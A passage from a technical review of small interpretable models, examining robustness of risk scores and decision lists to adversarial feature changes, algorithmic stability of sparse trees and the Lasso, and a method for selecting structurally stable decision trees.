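The weights come from boost-by-majority, an algorithm that Yoav Freund published in 1995. Most other boosting methods would give the conditions arbitrary decimal weights, which are harder to add up by hand.

On data from a bank's marketing calls, BBM-RS produced a score with five conditions. A client gets 4 points if the bank has called before and 4 if a measure of employment change is below −1. The client also gets 2 points each for being 75 or older, receiving a call in the first quarter and having had a successful previous call. If the total exceeds 7, the model predicts that the client will open an account.

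The shift in the second step makes the classifier robust. Raising a feature can never lower the score, so the worst an attacker with a budget of τ can do to a positive example is to lower every feature by τ, which produces exactly the shifted example from training. If the score classifies the shifted example correctly, it also correctly classifies every example within τ of the original. With τ = γ/2, the shifted data keep half of their margin, so the boosting still works. Given enough training data, the classifier reaches an adversarial accuracy of at least 1 − ε against changes of up to γ/2, with a number of conditions proportional to log(1/ε)/γ².

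Moshkovitz and colleagues correctly describe a risk score as a decision tree in which every node on a level tests the same condition, but the tree can be much larger than the score. Eleven one-point conditions, each on a different yes-or-no feature, fit on a card, but the equivalent tree has 924 leaves, even if each path stops as soon as the outcome is certain. The guarantee therefore applies to a short scorecard and not to a small tree.

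The scorecard also resists some flips of yes-or-no features. A client who meets all five of the bank's conditions has 14 points, and an attacker who flips one feature can remove at most 4. A single flip can still change the decision for a client with exactly 8 points.

### Thirteen data sets

Moshkovitz and colleagues tested BBM-RS on 13 data sets of 270 to 41,188 records each, on subjects such as credit risk, heart disease, spam and reoffending. They scaled all features to between 0 and 1 and first measured how close the data were to being separated.

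Eight data sets were already *r*-separated, but the test required an *r* of only 0.00001. In the spam data, the closest emails with different labels are 0.000063 apart, which gives no protection against a change of 0.05. For data with only yes-or-no features, separation means that no two identical records have different labels. A coarse version of the Broward data does not meet even this condition. It includes 852 identical records of men aged between 26 and 46 with no juvenile offences and more than three priors, of whom 542 reoffended and 310 did not. To separate this data set, Moshkovitz and colleagues had to remove 32% of the records.

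Moshkovitz and colleagues used an approximate method to remove between 0% and 35% of the records so that a weighted sum could separate each data set. They conclude that the separability assumption is approximately correct for these data, which seems too generous. They removed 10% of the records from the bank data, but removing the 11% of clients who opened an account would have made the data trivially separable, since only one class would remain. After the removals, the margin was below 0.001 in six of the 13 data sets. Even at γ = 0.001, the theory guarantees robustness only to changes of 0.0005 and allows millions of conditions, so it can't explain how well the scorecards did on those six data sets.

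The other methods in the comparison were CART, LCPA (which Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin designed to find accurate risk scores) and a robust tree algorithm that Hongge Chen and colleagues published in 2019. Moshkovitz and colleagues set the robust trees' radius and BBM-RS's τ to 0.05, and averaged the results over ten random divisions into training and test data. They measured size as the number of splits in a tree or conditions in a score. For robustness, they took 100 correctly classified test records and found the smallest change that would alter the prediction, allowing every feature to change at once. The table gives their results for the seven data sets with some continuous features. Each cell lists CART, robust trees, LCPA and BBM-RS, in that order.

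| Data | Size | Accuracy | Smallest change that alters the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (second version) | 30.0 / 30.7 / 13.8 / 4.5 | 91% / 90% / 90% / 90% | 0.12 / 0.18 / 0.10 / 0.50 |
| Breast cancer | 15.2 / 7.4 / 6.0 / 11.0 | 94% / 94% / 96% / 96% | 0.23 / 0.29 / 0.28 / 0.27 |
| Diabetes | 31.2 / 27.9 / 6.0 / 2.1 | 74% / 73% / 76% / 65% | 0.08 / 0.08 / 0.09 / 0.15 |
| Heart disease | 20.3 / 13.6 / 11.9 / 9.5 | 76% / 79% / 82% / 82% | 0.23 / 0.31 / 0.14 / 0.32 |
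| Ionosphere (radar) | 11.3 / 8.6 / 17.9 / 6.8 | 89% / 92% / 88% / 86% | 0.15 / 0.25 / 0.07 / 0.28 |
| Mammography | 27.4 / 12.4 / 7.2 / 1.9 | 79% / 79% / 79% / 77% | 0.47 / 0.50 / 0.21 / 0.50 |
| Spam | 153.9 / 72.3 / 29.5 / 5.6 | 92% / 87% / 88% / 79% | 0.00 / 0.04 / 0.02 / 0.05 |

Across the 13 data sets, BBM-RS had the smallest models on nine and the best robustness on 11. Six of those 11 are ties at 0.50, and five of the ties are on data with only yes-or-no features. On such data, a tree puts every threshold halfway between 0 and 1, so it scores 0.50 without any robust training. The lead on heart disease, 0.32 against 0.31, is within the standard error. The second bank data set shows the clearest advantage in robustness, but the 90% accuracy there is only one percentage point better than predicting "no" for everyone.

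BBM-RS came within three percentage points of the most accurate method on nine data sets and trailed it by 6 to 20 points on the other four. On the diabetes data set, its model with two conditions was 65% accurate, the same as always predicting the more common label. Such models score well on the robustness measure because it excludes misclassified records and because a model that rarely changes its prediction is hard to attack.

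The robust trees had fewer splits than CART's on 11 of the 13 data sets. On the seven data sets in the table, they withstood changes at least as large on average as CART's trees did, and they lost noticeable accuracy only on the spam data. The experiment shows that training for robustness needn't make a tree bigger, but it didn't hold size fixed, so it can't show whether small trees are more robust in general.

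Varying τ on the spam data suggests why. With no shift, BBM-RS used 22.5 conditions on average, and a change of 0.006 could alter a prediction. With τ = 0.25, it used 2.3 conditions and withstood changes of up to 0.33, but was less accurate. A large shift makes a feature useless if its values for the two labels are close together, and the algorithm stops when no remaining condition is right on more than 51% of the weighted examples. In this case the scores became small because they had to be robust. Making a model small by other means, such as a penalty on rules, need not make it robust.

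### How much data it takes to learn a robust list

A robust classifier may exist but be hard to find from a limited sample. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*, study how many training records a learner needs. Their records have *n* yes-or-no features, and the true labels follow a decision list with at most *k* conditions per rule. They use the exact-in-the-ball reading, in which the correct label for an altered record is the one the true list gives it.

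Some assumption about the population is necessary. In her thesis, Gourdeau gives an example with two features that always have the same value. The true rule copies either the first feature or the second. These two possible rules agree on every real record, so a learner can't tell them apart with any amount of data, but flipping one feature makes them disagree. Whatever the learner returns, its robust risk is at least one half for one of the two rules. Gourdeau extends the argument to every class of classifiers except trivial ones, which contain either a single function or two functions that disagree on every input.

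The positive results therefore assume that the distribution is log-Lipschitz, meaning that flipping one feature changes the probability of a record by at most a factor of α. With α = 1, all records are equally likely. Under this assumption, any *s* feature values occur together with probability at least (1 + α)⁻ˢ, so every such combination appears in a large enough sample. Common ways of coding tabular data break this assumption. The coarse Broward data, for example, have separate features for "under 21" and "under 23", and nobody is under 21 without also being under 23.

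For any fixed *k*, Gourdeau and colleagues prove that a sample of polynomial size is enough for robust learning if the attacker can flip at most log *n* of the *n* features (about 10 out of 1,000, using base 2). The learner can use Rivest's ordinary 1987 algorithm for decision lists, with a much stricter target for the error rate, instead of a special robust algorithm.

Gourdeau's proof for rules with a single condition shows why the error rate on unaltered records controls the robust risk. Suppose the learned list and the true list disagree on a record that both classify within their first *d* rules. At most 2*d* feature values determine this outcome, so the lists disagree on at least a share (1 + α)⁻²ᵈ of all records. If the error rate is below that share, no such record exists, and an attacker can cause an error only by altering a record so that it passes the first *d* rules of one of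 the lists. This requires making *d* conditions fail at once. A typical record meets a sizeable fraction of them, so log *n* flips are not enough when *d* is a large enough multiple of log *n*. With *d* of this size, the required error rate shrinks only polynomially with *n*.

Longer rules are harder to handle. The usual shortcut is to treat each combination of conditions as a new feature and learn a list with single-condition rules, but flipping one original feature can change many new ones, so a small budget of flips can become a large one. Gourdeau proves the result separately for two easier cases, lists with at most two conditions per rule and lists whose conditions contain no negations. The degree of the polynomial grows polynomially with *k* in these cases, but exponentially for general lists.

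A polynomial data requirement can still be impractically large. For general lists, the degree in 1/ε is of the order of 8ᵏ(1 + α)^(2k²), where ε is the maximum robust risk allowed. With *k* = 3 and all records equally likely, that is about 134 million. Even for single-condition rules, a target risk of 10% puts *d* at about 48, so with fewer than 48 features the proof requires the learner to recover the whole list exactly. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that an algorithm designed for robustness might need less data.

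A larger budget makes the problem much harder. Take two rules that each require 20 features to be true and share no features, and suppose all records are equally likely. Each rule holds for about one record in a million, so a sample of a few thousand will almost certainly contain only negatives, which makes it impossible to tell which rule is the true one. But about half of all records have at least 10 of a rule's 20 features, and an attacker with 10 flips can supply the rest. Gourdeau and colleagues use pairs like this to prove that the sample must grow exponentially with the number of flips. The result also covers decision lists, because a list can express any such rule.

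### Why small trees are easier to get exactly right

In the same thesis, Gourdeau relates the standard error of decision trees to their robust error under log-Lipschitz distributions. A learned tree and the true tree disagree wherever a path to "yes" in one overlaps a path to "no" in the other. If both trees have depth at most three, at most six feature values define each overlap, so it contains at least 1/64 of all records when every record is equally likely. A learned tree with an error rate below 1/64 therefore can't disagree with the true tree anywhere, and its exact-in-the-ball risk is zero for any number of flips. For trees of depth 10, the error rate would have to be below about one in a million.

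Short rules have the same advantage. Suppose the true rule predicts "yes" when three particular features out of 20 are all true. A simple learner starts by requiring all 20 features and drops each one that is false in some positive example. By Gourdeau's bound, 96 records drawn uniformly at random are enough for the learner to find the exact rule with 95% probability. If the rule requires ten features, the bound rises to about 12,300 records.

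### The same rule under different attacks

These results may seem to contradict the theorem that short rule lists are vulnerable. They don't, because that theorem keeps each record's original label and lets the attacker flip whole features. The three-feature rule gives different results depending on these choices, even when the learner has found it exactly:

| Attack | Label of the altered record | Adversarial accuracy |
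|---|---|---|
| Any number of flips | Whatever the true rule gives | 100% |
| One flip | The original label | 50% |
| A change below 0.1 in every underlying measurement | The original label | 100%, if no record lies within 0.1 of a threshold |

In the second row, the attacker succeeds against the one-eighth of records that meet all three conditions and the three-eighths that miss exactly one. A classifier that always predicts "no" would have an adversarial accuracy of 87.5% under the same attack, although it misses every positive. The third row describes the setting of Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which the gap between the labels protects the rule. The yes-or-no features in the first two rows have no such gap.

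Lengthening the rule to ten features reduces the risk from one flip under the original labels from 50% to about 1%, mostly because positives become rarer. Only one record in 1,024 now meets every condition. An attacker can still turn any such record into a "no" with one flip, as with the shorter rule.

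## What theory says about sparsity and stability

Three published arguments about sparsity and stability seem to contradict one another. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) prove in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* that a sparse learning algorithm cannot be stable. Arsov, Pavlovski and Kocarev also argue against small trees in *Stability of decision trees and logistic regression*, because they hold that trees become more stable as they gain leaves. Hsu and colleagues argue the opposite, that a sparse model is stable because training penalises the number of leaves. The three arguments use different definitions of stability, and the last two contain steps that fail for decision trees.

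### Four measures of one record's influence

Uniform and hypothesis stability are two of four measures that Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, define for the removal of one of *m* training records. Each puts a limit β on a different quantity:

| Kind of stability | What β limits |
|---|---|
| Uniform | The largest change in the loss on any record, for any training set and any removal |
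| Hypothesis | The average change in the loss on a new record |
| Pointwise hypothesis | The average change in the loss on the removed record itself |
| Error | The change in the overall error rate, for any training set |

They call an algorithm stable if β shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*. Uniform stability at that rate keeps the training error close to the true error. For a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability 1 − δ

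$$R \le R_{\text{emp}} + 2\beta + (4m\beta + 1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where *R* is the true error and *R*emp the training error. With 10,000 records, β = 1/*m* and δ = 0.05, the true error exceeds the training error by at most about six percentage points.

### Why the Lasso is unstable

*Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) gives the proof for a single algorithm, the Lasso, which fits a weighted sum of the features to a numerical target and encourages sparsity by penalizing the sum of the absolute weights. The proof requires only a weak form of sparsity, in which the algorithm can put all the weight on one of two identical features and none on the other. The total number of features in the model doesn't matter.

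Suppose that in 1,000 records, feature A is either 1 or −1, and feature B and the target both equal A. One more record has A = 0, B = 1 and a target of 0. With a suitable penalty, the Lasso gives A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0, so it predicts exactly 0 for the extra record. If we remove that record, a weight of 0.9 on B fits the rest equally well, so the Lasso may return that solution instead and predict 0.9 for the removed record. Always favouring A in a tie doesn't help, because the same problem then arises with an extra record that has A = 1, B = 0 and a target of 0. Adding more records of the first kind doesn't help either, because A and B stay tied.

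Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, so it tends to split the weight evenly, at about 0.45 each. Removing the extra record then changes the prediction for that record by only about 0.001. Xu and colleagues show that the Lasso's uniform stability can be no better than its largest possible loss on a record with a target of 0, in data with half as many features. Ridge regression's uniform stability bound shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*.

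The Lasso is nevertheless robust to noise in the features. The same paper proves that its solution minimizes the worst-case error when an adversary can add a limited amount of noise to each feature's column of training values. A method can thus be robust to this kind of noise and still be unstable when a single record is removed.

### Two identical columns in a tree

The same construction works for decision trees with a penalty for each leaf. Let A and B be yes-or-no features that agree on 1,000 records, with "yes" on half of them, and let the label equal A. A tree that splits on A and a tree that splits on B both have two leaves and make no errors. Splitting on both features along one path would add a leaf without correcting any errors, so the penalty rules it out.

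If a record with A = no, B = yes and the label "no" is added, only the split on A classifies every record correctly, so an optimal solver returns it. Without that record, the solver may return the split on B, which misclassifies it. If the solver always breaks ties in favor of A, a record with A = yes, B = no and the label "no" has the same effect. In either case, removing one record can raise the loss on it from 0 to 1, which is the worst possible value for uniform stability.

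A method with no leaf penalty that stops splitting when its leaves are pure behaves in the same way, so the penalty isn't the cause. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that when a classifier outputs only labels and the loss counts errors, uniform stability can only be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the algorithm always returns the same classifier. Kutin and Niyogi (2002) make the same observation in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*. We can turn any training set into any other by replacing one record at a time, so if no single replacement changes a prediction, every training set leads to the same classifier.

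A tree with a thousand leaves therefore fails this test just as a tree with two leaves does, so the theorem is no reason to prefer the larger tree. Letting leaves predict probabilities doesn't remove the instability, because the probability for the removed record also jumps from 0 to 1. Averaging the two trees would make the jump smaller, as ridge regression does, but the average uses both features.

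Kutin and Niyogi also consider a weaker requirement, which allows exceptions for a small share of training sets but still applies to the worst record. Even a one-split tree can fail it. In their example, the learner places a threshold between the largest "no" value and the smallest "yes" value, at a point that depends on the mean of all the training values. Replacing a record usually moves the threshold slightly, which changes the label of any input between the old and new positions. Another way of choosing the threshold meets the requirement with the same kind of tree, so the difference comes from how the learner chooses among equally good models.

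### Copies that agree on real records

The duplicate-column example requires a record on which the two copies differ. If A and B are equal throughout the population, no such record exists. Swapping one for the other then changes the feature named in the printed tree but not hypothesis stability, which averages over real records. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) proposes telling users which features are substitutes. If X1 and X2 are interchangeable, and so are X3 and X4, there are four equivalent two-feature models, and the paper describes reporting all four as more natural than picking one.

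The two blood measurements described earlier are near-copies of this kind. With 1,000 training records, removing one at random switches the tree to the other measurement about once in 560 removals. Because the two trees give different predictions for only 2% of patients, the average change in the loss is about 0.00004, far below 1/*m* = 0.001. A learning algorithm can therefore have excellent hypothesis stability even if its tree changes in half of all retrainings on new samples, partly because removing one record is a much smaller change than drawing a new sample.

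### Do more leaves make a tree more stable?

The claim in *Stability of decision trees and logistic regression* concerns hypothesis stability. For a tree with *v* leaves, the paper derives a limit of β ≤ 1/*v* as follows:

1. The removed record belongs to one leaf, so only predictions in that leaf can change.
2. A new record falls into that leaf with a probability equal to the leaf's share of the population.
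3. The *v* shares add up to 1, so the average share is 1/*v*.

Arsov and his co-authors conclude that larger, balanced trees are more stable. They describe a tree with one split as a typical unstable algorithm, with a stability of "only 1/2".

Step 1 assumes the splits stay fixed. But retraining without the record may produce a different split at the root, which can change predictions anywhere in the tree.

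Step 3 assumes balanced leaves. The removed record is more likely to come from a large leaf than a small one. If leaf *k* has a share *p*ₖ of the population, the chance that the removed record and a new record fall into the same leaf is the sum of *p*ₖ² over all leaves. This sum is at least 1/*v*, and it equals 1/*v* only when all leaves are the same size. For four leaves with shares of 91%, 3%, 3% and 3%, it is 0.83, whereas 1/*v* is 0.25.

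Even with fixed splits and balanced leaves, 1/*v* is only an upper limit. Removing a record changes a leaf's prediction only if the vote among its training records is nearly tied. Suppose 1,000 records fall evenly into the leaves, each leaf predicts its majority label, and ties go to "yes". The average change in the loss on a new record is then:

| | 4 leaves, 250 records each | 200 leaves, 5 records each |
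|---|---|---|
| The limit 1/*v* | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Labels are "yes" with probability 70% | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0004 |
| Labels are coin flips | 0.006 | 0.0009 |

When the labels follow a clear pattern, the small tree is far more stable, because one record out of 250 will almost never change the majority. Under these assumptions, extra leaves help when the labels are close to coin flips, but then neither tree predicts anything useful.

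The paper compares a leaf to the *k* nearest neighbours of a record, with *k* = *m*/*v*, so the simple limit *k*/*m* for the nearest-neighbour method becomes 1/*v*. Bousquet and Elisseeff had already warned against reading too much into such limits. They found it counter-intuitive that the nearest-neighbour limit is lower for a small *k*, since a decision seems more robust to noise when more neighbours vote. They also quote a sharper limit, (4/*m*)√(*k*/2π). If the analogy held exactly, this sharper limit would be about 0.025 for a tree with four leaves and 1,000 records, a tenth of 1/*v*, and it would shrink as the data grew, while 1/*v* would stay at 0.25.

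### The variance of deep trees

Arsov and his co-authors then substitute 1/*v* for β in Bousquet and Elisseeff's inequality for the true error, which requires uniform stability. The resulting bound cannot be right. If a tree is grown on 10,000 records with coin-flip labels until every record has its own leaf, the training error is zero and β would be 1/10,000. The inequality would then put the true error at no more than about 6%, although it is actually 50%.

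Another result from Bousquet and Elisseeff shows what 1/*v* leaves out. For any algorithm that ignores the order of its training records, the average gap between the true error and the training error equals the average increase in loss on a training record when another record replaces it in the training set. The tree that memorised the coin flips has a gap of 50 percentage points. It classifies each training record correctly only because it was trained on that record, and would otherwise get half of them wrong. This is the familiar variance of deep trees, and pointwise hypothesis stability reflects it.

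The experiment in *Stability of decision trees and logistic regression* doesn't support the 1/*v* argument. It used 20 artificial training records with ten features each, and measured changes in the loss on those same records. As the stated number of leaves rose from 8 to 256, the measured hypothesis stability improved from 0.048 to 0.026. But 20 records can occupy at most 20 leaves, and this limit was the same for the trees listed with 64, 128 and 256 leaves. Something other than size must explain the improvement from 0.042 to 0.026 among those three.

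### How much a small tree reveals about its data

Hsu and colleagues study the privacy of small trees by asking how much someone who sees a tree can learn about its training data. They measure this as mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the tree reduces uncertainty about the data. For a tree with *L* leaves over *d* yes-or-no features, they prove that this information is at most on the order of *L* log *d*.

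The proof counts trees. A tree can't carry more information than it takes to pick it out from a list of all possible trees, and that list has at most

$$C_{L-1}\,(2d)^{L-1}\,2^{L}$$

entries. The Catalan number *C* counts the possible shapes. Each of the *L* − 1 splits uses one of *d* features in one of two directions, and each leaf predicts one of two labels. With 20 features and four leaves, this gives 5 × 40³ × 2⁴, or about 5.1 million trees, which is 22 bits. With 16 leaves it gives 119 bits, so each extra leaf adds about eight. A training set of 1,000 such records can hold up to 21,000 bits.

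Because the theorem holds for any training algorithm, it can't establish stability by itself. For example, an algorithm could count the men in the training data and return "always yes" if the number is even and "always no" if it is odd. Its output has a single leaf and carries at most one bit, yet removing one man reverses every prediction. If half the records are men, hypothesis stability is therefore 0.5. Hsu and colleagues say that low information and stability often occur together because regularisation produces both, but they don't claim that low information causes stability.

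The number of leaves limits how much a model can memorise. A standard inequality bounds the average gap between a model's true error and its training error by √(*I*/(2*m*)), where *m* is the number of records and *I* is the information the model carries about them, in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). For 1,000 records and 20 features, this average gap is at most 9 percentage points with four leaves and 20 points with 16 leaves.

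For optimal trees, this leads to a limit on pointwise hypothesis stability. If a solver minimises the training error under a hard limit on the number of leaves, adding a record to the training set can never increase the loss on that record. Otherwise, the tree trained without the record would have a lower error on the enlarged set than the new tree. Pointwise hypothesis stability is therefore the average leave-one-out error (the error on each record when training omits it) minus the average training error. The limits of 9 and 20 points apply to this difference almost unchanged, with a correction of about 1/*m*. This is an advantage of small trees, but it concerns only their predictions on their own training records.

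### Why the theorem on kernel methods doesn't cover trees

To support the link between regularisation and stability, Hsu and colleagues cite a theorem by Bousquet and Elisseeff about kernel methods. These include support vector machines and extend weighted sums of features to more flexible functions. They minimise the average loss plus λ‖*f*‖², where ‖*f*‖ measures the size of the function *f*. The theorem assumes that the loss is convex in the prediction and changes by at most σ when the prediction changes by one unit. It also assumes a bound κ on the size of the inputs, as the kernel measures it. Uniform stability then satisfies

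$$\beta \le \frac{\sigma^2\kappa^2}{2\lambda m}$$

With σ = κ = 1, λ = 0.01 and 1,000 records, β is at most 0.05, and doubling λ halves this limit.

The squared penalty makes the objective curve upwards like a bowl, so moving away from the lowest point raises the objective by an amount proportional to λ times the square of the distance. Removing one record can offset this increase only by an amount proportional to the distance divided by *m*. The two amounts are equal at a distance proportional to 1/(λ*m*), so removing a record can't move the solution further than that.

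A leaf penalty does not produce such a bowl-shaped objective. No tree lies halfway between a split on A and a split on B, and the number of errors changes in jumps. The penalty is also the same for both trees, so increasing λ does not help keep the solver from switching between them.

Wibisono, Rosasco and Poggio (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Uniform Stability of Regularization Algorithms*, show that a penalty guarantees uniform stability if it is strongly convex on bounded domains, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The Lasso's penalty is convex but not strongly convex. In the example with two identical columns, it is the same however a weight of 0.9 is divided between A and B. Regularisation therefore brings uniform stability only if the penalty has the right shape, and a count of leaves does not have that shape.

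### What holds for each kind of stability

A method that trains a single tree and outputs only labels cannot be uniformly stable unless it ignores its data, whatever the tree's size. Error stability is easier to obtain. Kutin and Niyogi report a proof by Michael Kearns and Dana Ron that minimising training error gives a weak form of error stability, for nearly all training sets, if the class of models has finite VC dimension (a measure of its capacity). Trees with a limited number of leaves over a fixed set of features meet this condition. Any one training record therefore has little effect on the overall accuracy of an optimal small tree, but it may still change which people the tree misclassifies.

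Hypothesis stability, prediction stability and structural stability all depend on the gap between the best tree's objective and the next best tree's. Replacing *K* of *n* training records changes any tree's error rate by at most *K*/*n*, an inequality that Hsu and colleagues use to study whole sets of near-optimal models. If the gap is more than 2*K*/*n*, replacing any *K* records can't change which tree the solver chooses. With 1,000 records, for example, a gap of 1.5 percentage points is enough for the choice to survive the replacement of any seven. The gap is zero when there are identical columns or two splits whose order doesn't matter. Predictions are still stable in those cases if the tied trees agree on every input and the gap between them and all other trees is large enough.

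Even a tree with one leaf can be unstable when its two possible predictions are about equally good. If the labels are coin flips, removing one of 1,000 records switches the choice between "always yes" and "always no" about 1.3% of the time. That gives a hypothesis stability of 0.013, or 13 times 1/*m*. If 70% of the labels are "yes", the choice practically never changes.

The strongest argument that sparsity helps stability is that there are fewer small trees to choose from. There are about 5 million trees with four leaves and up to 2¹¹⁹ with 16. Having fewer candidates makes it more likely that one tree has a clear lead, but doesn't guarantee it. The penalty per leaf, λ, can also widen or narrow the lead. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.02 adds two percentage points to the lead of a three-leaf tree over a five-leaf tree with the same accuracy. But if the best extra split corrects exactly 2% of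 the records, the same increase creates a tie between the trees with and without that split, and replacing a single record can then change which tree the solver returns.

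## How much small trees change when the training data change

When the training data change, an optimal solver returns a different tree only if another tree now scores better as a whole. A greedy algorithm such as CART can return a different tree whenever one split scores better than the split it would have chosen before, even if the finished trees are equally good. The root split matters most, because it determines which records the algorithm uses to choose the splits below.

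### A near-tie at the root

Suppose a training set has 100 records, half labelled "yes" and half "no", with four yes-or-no features. Feature A matches the label on all but 20 records (10 of each label), and feature C is true on exactly those 20. Feature B matches the label on all but 21 other records (10 "yes" and 11 "no"), and feature D is true on exactly those 21.

CART puts A at the root because A leaves 20 errors and B leaves 21. It then splits both branches on C, which gives a tree with four leaves and no errors.

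Now remove two of the "no" records that B gets wrong. A still leaves 20 errors, but B leaves only 19, so B goes to the root and D separates the labels in both branches. Losing 2% of the records has produced a tree that shares no features with the first. Both trees classify all 98 remaining records correctly, but they agree on only 8 of the 16 possible combinations of the four features. (CART scores a split by how mixed the labels are in each branch, not by errors, but it ranks A and B in the same order here.)

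Leo Breiman, one of CART's inventors, analysed this instability in 1996 and traced it to near-ties among models. In 2001 he wrote that randomly removing 2–3% of the training data can produce quite a different tree, as Bénard, Biau and colleagues recount in *SIRUS* (2019). His remedies, bagging and random forests, average many trees grown on resampled data, so they don't produce a single readable tree. He left open whether a more stable single-tree version of CART exists.

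Optimal training avoids the failure in this example, but small changes in the data can still change the tree. An optimal solver compares whole trees, and neither four-leaf tree makes any errors before or after the deletion, so the deletion leaves them tied. Adding one record on which they disagree would break the tie and determine which tree is optimal, as in the earlier example with two identical columns. Bertsimas and Digalakis report that optimal trees are more stable than greedy ones but still unstable, which is consistent with the five different lists that CORELS returned in ten runs on the Broward data.

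*COMNETS* (2025), a paper on wireless networks, reports a more optimistic result. TAO, a non-greedy training method, reportedly produced the same tree structure from 50%, 75% and 100% of the training data. The evidence is weak because it comes from one data set. The splits were weighted sums of features, and the weights did change slightly.

### Measuring the distance between two trees

To measure structural change, Bertsimas and Digalakis treat a tree as a collection of paths. Each path allows every feature a certain range and ends in a label. For numerical features, the distance between paths *p* and *q* is

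$$d(p,q)=\sum_j \frac{|u_j^p-u_j^q|+|l_j^p-l_j^q|}{2(u_j-l_j)}+\mu\,[\text{labels differ}]$$

On path *p*, feature *j* ranges from *l*ⱼᵖ to *u*ⱼᵖ, and its full range is *l*ⱼ to *u*ⱼ. The bracket is 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise, and the constant μ is the weight given to a difference in labels. For trees of depth *D*, the suggested value is μ = 2*D*, which gives labels and ranges equal weight. Categorical features have a similar term.

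The distance between two trees is the total over the cheapest way of pairing up their paths. Take two trees that use age (0 to 100) and a blood marker (0 to 10):

```
Tree 1                           Tree 2
age > 50?                        marker > 4?
├─ no:  predict no               ├─ no:  predict no
└─ yes: marker > 4?              └─ yes: age > 50?
        ├─ no:  predict no               ├─ no:  predict no
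        └─ yes: predict yes              └─ yes: predict yes
```

Both have depth two, so μ = 4. The distances between their paths are:

| Tree 1's paths | Tree 2: marker 0–4, "no" | Tree 2: age 0–50, marker 4–10, "no" | Tree 2: age 50–100, marker 4–10, "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 0–50, "no" | 0.55 | **0.20** | 4.70 |
| Age 50–100, marker 0–4, "no" | **0.25** | 1.00 | 4.50 |
| Age 50–100, marker 4–10, "yes" | 4.75 | 4.50 | **0.00** |

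For instance, the 0.20 in the first row is the difference between the two paths' lower bounds for the marker, 0 and 4, divided by twice the marker's range of 10. The pairing with the smallest total, in bold, adds up to 0.45. The largest possible distance between trees of depth *D* is 2ᴰ(2*D* + μ), or 32 here, so the distance between these two trees is 1.4% of the maximum.

Yet the two trees give the same prediction for every input, since both predict "yes" exactly when age is above 50 and the marker is above 4. If we instead keep Tree 1's structure and move its age threshold from 50 to 60, the distance is only 0.15, but the prediction changes for everyone in their fifties with a marker above 4. The tree distance is therefore smaller for the change that alters predictions than for the one that doesn't.

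Bertsimas and Digalakis say that their encoding overcomes Turney's objection about logically equivalent trees. It does so only when reordering the splits leaves the set of paths unchanged, as in a complete tree that splits on the marker in both branches. A distance above zero may still be right for a physician here, because Tree 1 uses age alone to reach a young patient's "no" and Tree 2 may use the marker.

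When one tree has more paths than the other, each leftover path adds a weight to the distance. The weight is the sum, over the features the path restricts, of the share of each feature it covers. Suppose we delete the marker question from Tree 1, so that everyone over 50 gets a "yes". The path for people over 50 with a low marker then has no match and adds 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The total distance is 1.1, more than twice the distance from rearranging the whole tree.

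### Selecting a stable tree

Bertsimas and Digalakis do not change how CART grows a tree. They grow many and choose among them:

1. Divide the training data at random into two batches.
2. Grow a first collection of trees on the first batch. Each tree gets its own resample of the records, and the settings vary, with maximum depths from 3 to 12 and minimum leaf sizes from 3 to 50 records.
3. Grow a second collection in the same way on both batches together, as if more patients had arrived.
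4. For each tree in the second collection, compute its average distance from the trees in the first, and its AUC on held-out data. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive above a random negative, so 0.5 is chance.)
5. Discard every tree that another tree beats on one measure without losing on the other. The trees that remain form the Pareto frontier.
6. Choose one tree from the frontier, for example the one with the smallest distance among those whose AUC is close enough to the best.

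The idea is that a tree close to many others, grown on different versions of the data, is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample. A comparison with ordinary cross-validation used records of 930 sarcoma patients and trees of depth four at most, grown first on half of the data and then on all of it. The cross-validated tree went from depth four to depth two and from five features to two, a distance of 11.2% of the maximum. The tree from the new method kept the same features and moved one threshold by about 7% of its range, a distance of 0.18%. These percentages understate the change because the maximum is extreme. In a separate test, randomly shifting every threshold by up to 100% gave an average distance of only 12.5%.

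They then ran the method on six health-care problems, randomly splitting the data for each into training and test sets ten times. The frontier contained five trees on average and never more than nine. The table compares the trees at its two ends, with results averaged over the six problems.

| | Tree with the highest AUC | Tree with the smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.800 | 0.763 |
| Average distance from the earlier trees | 4.06 | 2.51 |
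| Nodes | 55.9 | 43.5 |
| Depth | 5.2 | 4.9 |

By this measure, stability improves by 38% while AUC falls by 0.037, or 4.6%. The method picks the tree closest to the first collection, and the 38% is measured by distance from that same collection, so it does not show how far a fresh retraining would move the tree. According to the paper, the held-out data in step 4 can be either validation or test data. If the same test data were used to pick the most accurate tree and to score it, that tree's AUC is too high and the loss in AUC is overstated.

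A more practical comparison is with the tree chosen by ordinary cross-validation. The tree with the smallest distance had a higher average AUC than the cross-validated tree in three of the six problems. This three-to-three result suggests that someone who now uses cross-validated CART might gain stability without losing much accuracy, but it does not support Bertsimas and Digalakis's conclusion that the tree with the smallest distance "strictly dominates" the cross-validated tree.

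### Were the stable trees stable because they were small?

In four of the six problems, the tree with the smallest distance was shallower and had fewer nodes than the tree with the highest AUC. Bertsimas and Digalakis interpret this as a sign that stability tends to lead to simpler trees. This is weak evidence, since a fair coin lands heads at least four times in six tosses about a third of the time.

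The measure itself also puts large trees at a disadvantage. Each extra path a tree has, relative to the tree it is compared with, adds to the distance, as the deleted marker question showed. The trees in the first collection were grown on fewer records with the same minimum leaf sizes, so they tend to be smaller. The full-data trees closest to them will also tend to be the smaller ones, even if size does not affect how the splits respond to new data.

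The stable trees are also not very sparse. If the node counts include leaves, as they do in the software used, a count of 43.5 nodes means about 22 leaves. The experiment compares moderately large trees with slightly larger ones, so it does not show how trees with four or five leaves behave.

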